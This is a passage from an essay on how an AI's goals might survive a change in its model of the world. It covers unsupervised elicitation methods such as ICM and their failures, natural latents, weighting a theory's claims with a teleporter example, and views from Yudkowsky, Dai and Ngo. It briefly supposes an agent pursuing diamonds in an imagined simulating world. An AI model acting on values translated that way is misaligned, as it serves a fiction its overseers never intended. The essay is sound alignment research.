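| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

Wen and colleagues also used a variant of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

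In Ramsey's terms, the consistency rule describes the role, and mutual predictability tests whether a candidate is natural for the language model. The naturalness test seems to matter more, since removing the consistency rule made results on misconceptions only moderately worse. On the helpfulness task, however, the method without the rule nearly always gave every example the same label.

Relying on which concepts are natural to the model also has a drawback. In one test of ICM, the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the instructions were only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. It can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model, and some human values may be as particular as a liking for poems that mention the sun.

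Everyday moral concepts do seem to be prominent. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to collections of moral judgments. With the Mistral 7B model, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on common-sense cases, but it rose only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons. The benchmarks record what crowd workers and internet users judged to be right, so high accuracy means the method found a concept close to theirs. A designer who wanted the more mature morality that Jackson and Pettit describe would need some further way to identify it.

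Later work makes ICM's numbers look less impressive. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that a much simpler method recovered 91–99% of the improvement that fine-tuning on correct labels would give. This method feeds the model's predictions back in as examples and makes the training labels consistent. They couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On the helpfulness task, accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also found that the consistency rule for the misconceptions task used the correct labels to decide which answers had to agree, which leaks information.

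In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests, and no method did reliably well on them. The tests covered the Burns method and a relative of ICM that takes less compute, but not fine-tuning on ICM's labels. When the text of a mathematics problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods' scores fell by more than ten percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution usually lowered scores by less than two points, presumably because tense is less prominent in the model. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. They also assigned about as much confidence to true-or-false judgments of political opinions as to judgments of arithmetic.

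These tests used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, which are far weaker than current ones. A stronger model may represent truth more prominently, but it may also do the same for other people's opinions. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

Mental states raise a similar problem, which matters for defining valuing by its role. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that a state inside a language model may fit the roles of both belief and acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, as a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance varies with the stakes, whereas belief is supposed to follow the evidence, so Friedman and Duede want researchers to change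 both and watch what the model does. Adding these facts about behaviour would make the role more demanding and could expose a false candidate that matches the right one in every situation tried so far.

### Natural latents

None of these searches guarantees that the concept it finds will carry over to another model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove such a guarantee for some concepts in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains how the observations are connected by using a latent variable, a quantity it infers but doesn't observe. Alice wants to be sure that her latent, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

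She can be sure if Λ meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Two well-separated chunks of the gas give almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about the other.

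The proof assumes that Bob's latent meets the mediation condition too, so it accounts for everything the two observations have in common. Redundancy means that each observation contains all the information about Λ, so this information is part of what they share, and Bob's latent must contain it. Redundancy is also necessary to guarantee a translation, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and Alice would then have to recover Λ from that observation alone.

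The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often in one batch almost always does so in the other, so knowing it for one batch leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

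This is the kind of criterion that Newman thought nobody could give. It picks out quantities by their role in prediction, without treating importance as basic. It also gives uniqueness, because any two natural latents over the same observations determine each other. The card in the box correctly fails the test, because the sensor reading is always the same and so nobody can work out from it which way up the card is. De Blanc's agent with the temperature goal does much better. If its quantum model makes the same predictions about two chunks of gas as its classical model did, and also explains how they are connected, then the old temperature is approximately a function of quantities in the new model.

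The guarantee doesn't cover an old model that predicted the observations wrongly. Natural latents also don't always exist. In the exact case, one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either observation alone and accounts for everything connecting the two.

Nobody has shown that human values meet these conditions. Wentworth and Lorell take their examples from physics and statistics. A person's pain might come fairly close, since their face and their words often give similar estimates of it, though people also hide or exaggerate pain. Fairness looks harder, because it isn't obvious which two parts of the world would each be enough to show how fair a society is, or why those parts should be independent once we know how fair it is.

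## The objection that nothing fills the role well enough

An agent in an ontological crisis has just learned that its old theory is false, so it may well find that nothing does everything the theory described.

### What an empty term does to a goal

If nothing fills the roles, the Ramsey sentence is false. The Carnap sentence is then true whatever the new terms name, because it is a conditional with the Ramsey sentence as its "if" part, and a conditional with a false "if" part is always true. It therefore puts no limit on what a word such as "phlogiston" names, whereas on Lewis's definition the word names nothing.

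A chemist can simply stop using the word. An agent built to increase the amount of phlogiston still has to act. Suppose its designer counts a world without phlogiston as worth zero, and the agent gives modern chemistry a probability of 0.999. The expected utility of an action a is then

EU(a) = 0.001 × U(a, if the phlogiston theory is true) + 0.999 × 0

The last term is zero for every action, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. The agent would devote itself to a world that it is almost sure doesn't exist. If it became completely certain of modern chemistry, it would be indifferent between all actions.

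### Weighing a theory's claims

Lewis's rule for near role-fillers can avoid both results, but it needs some measure of nearness. A simple one splits the theory into separate claims, gives each claim i a weight wᵢ so that the weights add up to 1, and scores each candidate x by

S(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ Cᵢ(x)

where Cᵢ(x) is 1 if claim i is true of x and 0 if it isn't. The term names the candidate with the highest score, provided that the score is above some minimum. Physicists who went on talking about atoms after splitting them were in effect giving indivisibility a low weight.

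An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. An agent values persons, and its old theory claims that a person persists through life, cannot be duplicated, and carries memory and character. The agent then adopts a detailed model of bodies and brains in which nothing has all three properties. The living body persists through life and cannot be duplicated, since a replica would be a second body, but it can go on living after brain damage has destroyed its memory and character. The psychological pattern, which is the brain organization that stores memories and produces character, also persists through life and carries memory and character, but a second brain could have the same pattern.

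| | Living body | Psychological pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Persists through life | 1 | 1 |
| Cannot be duplicated | 1 | 0 |
| Carries memory and character | 0 | 1 |
| Score with equal weights | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Score with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Score with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Now suppose somebody invents a teleporter that scans a traveller, destroys the body and assembles an exact copy elsewhere. If "person" names the body, every trip kills someone and the agent should try to shut the machine down, but if it names the pattern, every traveller arrives safely and the agent might run the machine as public transport. With equal weights the two candidates tie, so "person" names nothing under Lewis's rule. If the minimum score were 0.9, "person" would also name nothing under any of these weights.

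More research wouldn't help, because the agent already knows everything the machine does. The card in the sealed box, by contrast, was either face up or face down, and the agent couldn't see which.

The result of weighting claims equally depends on how the designer counts them, so equal weights aren't neutral. If memory and character are separate claims, the pattern satisfies three out of four and the body only two, so the pattern wins. Requiring only that most of the original three claims be true doesn't decide between the candidates, because both pass. The agent could instead divide the value equally between body and pattern, though that is also a choice of weights. Teleporting someone would then count as losing half a life, so the agent would do it only to save them from a danger that was more likely than not to kill them.

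Discussions of ontological crises tend to avoid cases like this. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, points out that these discussions typically use examples where it seems fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

### Rescuing what people valued

Heat is one of those easier examples. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in 2016, in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, to argue against treating such terms as empty. People who valued warmth for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles and conclude that there is no warmth in the universe. Yudkowsky replies that valuable things can be made of parts. Warm water still contains heat, which is the motion of its particles. He argues that by default, when X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X.

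Yudkowsky offers this as a recommendation about what to value. Physicists have discovered only that heat isn't fundamental. Saying "There is no such thing as heat" adds the claim that only fundamental heat would be worth having, which is a value judgement that people can reject. Someone could consistently stop caring about warmth or care about the motion of particles, so consistency is no reason to choose one over the other. He instead addresses people who are still confused, and suggests that it wouldn't be very sensible for them to end up valuing nothing.

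This is a good reason not to set the minimum score so high that nothing passes. Yudkowsky also gives some guidance on the weights, which in effect is to give none to a claim that people made only because of a factual mistake. Suppose people had thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, and had decided that they valued the fluid. The closest thing to it in modern physics might be electricity, but he doesn't think they should start valuing electricity. They could go back to the good feelings they had about warmth before the theory, and attach those to the new physics. Similarly, someone who believed that goodness is whatever God wants, and who then loses faith, could return to earlier moral intuitions instead of looking for the nearest thing to a God.

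For the teleporter, this might favour the pattern. If people think persons can't be duplicated only because they once believed in souls, that claim is dropped. But they may feel that each person is unique without having a theory. Yudkowsky also suggests asking what people would have thought if they had grown up knowing the truth. Children who took the teleporter to school would presumably see nothing wrong with it, but they might feel the same even if every trip killed someone.

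He leaves some cases open. Someone might believe in private property for reasons that involve no factual error, and then wonder whether anyone can own atoms, given that bodies exchange them with the air all day. That person could carry the whole theory over to the new physics or start again from feelings about ownership and reward. Yudkowsky lists three rules that a superintelligence might follow when it works out what people would want:

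- keep their moral theories unless this takes an enormous stretch;
- be sceptical of theories that they reached by fragile reasoning;
- use only the intuitions they had before any theory.

Using only the intuitions could lose a lot. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology seems to have helped bring about opposition to slavery, so people may have reached some of their best moral beliefs through factual mistakes. He considers letting one person look at the results of the different rules and choose, but counters that ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future that cared little for a glorious death in battle.

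### How people manage without an answer

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI, doubts that people know how to translate their values. To face the crisis fully, we would have to rebuild our model of the world on actual physics and translate our values into it at the same time. Dai thinks that in practice we keep our everyday ontology and values, and consult physics only where it improves a prediction. That way, nobody has to decide exactly which movements of particles amount to pain. If Dai is right, people's ease with modern physics doesn't show that they have a set of weights to give to a machine.

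People on LessWrong disagreed in 2026 about how easy this is. The dispute began with *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which argues that a highly intelligent agent that keeps improving itself is unlikely to stay devoted to a trivial goal. An agent that wants paperclips has to keep the concept of a paperclip coherent through every change of ontology, so it has to keep translating between fundamental physics and a rough human idea of bent wire. According to the essay, this effort could make the agent lose to rivals that pursue power more directly.

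One reader objected that people easily keep their goals through such changes. Physics students, for instance, don't usually change their taste in art after a course in quantum mechanics. Another reader answered that the effect depends on the change. Losing belief in a creator God can transform a person's goals, and a new view of personal identity is more likely to transform them than learning what solid objects are made of.

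Dai's account fits both replies. The students still believe in paintings, so they haven't lost anything their taste in art referred to, whereas the believer's goals referred to God. The students can also leave open whether a person is a body or a pattern because nobody has built a teleporter, but an AI able to build one would have to decide. The effort of translation is also a separate problem from the choice of weights, since even an agent with unlimited computing power would have to decide what counts as a paperclip.

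When people do have to choose, they can go several ways. Imagine a belief system that justifies almost everything as a way to make dead ancestors happy, and people who then stop believing that the ancestors are around to be happy. A participant in another online discussion listed four responses that might tempt them:

- give up the values that depended on the ancestors, and pursue only the few that didn't;
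- value all the same things, but no longer for the ancestors' sake;
- value all the same things for the sake of a more abstract "happiness of the ancestors", which doesn't require them to exist;
- keep most of their values, but revise them where ancestor worship had distorted their view of what matters.

Suppose these people tend graves, keep promises to the dying and never marry outside the clan. If they treat the ancestors' existence as essential, they will give up all three practices. If they treat it as dispensable, or replace it with something more abstract, they will keep all three. If they instead revise their values, they might keep the promises and drop the marriage rule. That seems the most sensible response, but they would have to judge each practice separately, and the old theory doesn't supply those judgements.

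### Whether reasonable choices converge

The weights would matter less if every reasonable choice led to similar values. In *Science-informed normativity*, Richard Ngo (2022) asks how far people's values converge or diverge as their ontologies improve. He imagines an egoist, who cares only about their own pleasure, and a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. Both come to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree, so they no longer believe in a single future self. The utilitarian's values hardly change, but Ngo argues that a reasonable egoist will start to care somewhat about people who are "partially them", and so may end up closer to the utilitarian.

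In another of Ngo's examples, two people with similar values come to disagree. Both make sacrifices to avoid coercing others, and both later come to see themselves as made up of many subagents that care about different things, such as a career, relationships or morality. One decides that only coercion of other people counts, while the other decides that it is also wrong for one subagent to pressure the rest with guilt, and so lets the moral subagent impose its will less often. Ngo doesn't think either answer is clearly the only reasonable one.

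His comparison helps show where a designer most needs the weights. The teleporter is hardly a problem for the utilitarian, since the copy will enjoy whatever the traveller would have enjoyed, but for the egoist, using it may mean dying. A goal that doesn't depend on who has an experience is safer from this change, though a new theory of pleasure could still disrupt it.

Ngo needs to limit what counts as a reasonable translation, because an agent could always pretend that the old ontology was true and act on its old values. He suggests translating our standards of rationality into the new ontology as well. If different standards converge, we can define "reasonable" by where they end up, and if they diverge strongly, "anything goes". Ngo is more hopeful about rationality than about morality, because results in areas like probability theory and game theory increasingly constrain rational behaviour.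 But those constraints are unlikely to settle what a person is, since an agent could be equally consistent whether it protected bodies or patterns.

### Human concepts and provisional ones

Another proposal is to let an AI predict the world with its own concepts but evaluate it with ours. The AI would work out what concepts people have and adjust them in ways that people would endorse on reflection. People can want more happiness even if happiness isn't part of fundamental physics, so an AI that understands physics doesn't need to discard the concept.

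But the AI's beliefs would have to stay unrestricted. If an agent that wants diamonds could believe only in classical atoms, it might explain quantum experiments by supposing that a giant computer made of classical atoms was simulating them. It would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world that contained the computer.

A more serious difficulty is that our concept of a person does not clearly settle the teleporter case, and a very capable AI would probably find many other options that fit human concepts badly. Stuart Armstrong works on concept extrapolation, which means extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he says that a car painted a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but that with extreme changes of ontology it can be "really not clear what to do".

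The proposal therefore depends on which adjustments people would endorse. It leaves the weights for people to supply, and the AI could ask them whenever its plans departed too far from what they would approve. But the AI would still have to know whom to ask. If its programmer stepped out of a teleporter, the AI would have to settle what a person is before it could decide whether this was still its programmer.

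In *Ah Motiva 2*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) warns against fixing a precise definition of values too early. He treats our present concepts of value as a provisional starting point for finding better ones, which would replace them by playing analogous roles. This resembles Ramsification, except that Lewis keeps the role fixed and looks for whatever fills it, while Benson-Tilsen allows the role to change too. Somebody then has to judge which later role is the right counterpart of the present one, and that judgment also requires weights.

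One of his examples suggests where they could come from. People who value parliamentary government needn't favour any particular budget or law. They want a parliament to decide such questions, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A parliament could debate the teleporter, hear from travellers and vote on whether to treat it as transport or as killing. Benson-Tilsen adds that a parliament unable to understand a new technology or way of thinking will lose power to those who can. An AI could explain its new ontology to the members, but the vote might depend on whether it says "the traveller arrives" or "the traveller dies and a replica walks out", which describe the same event.
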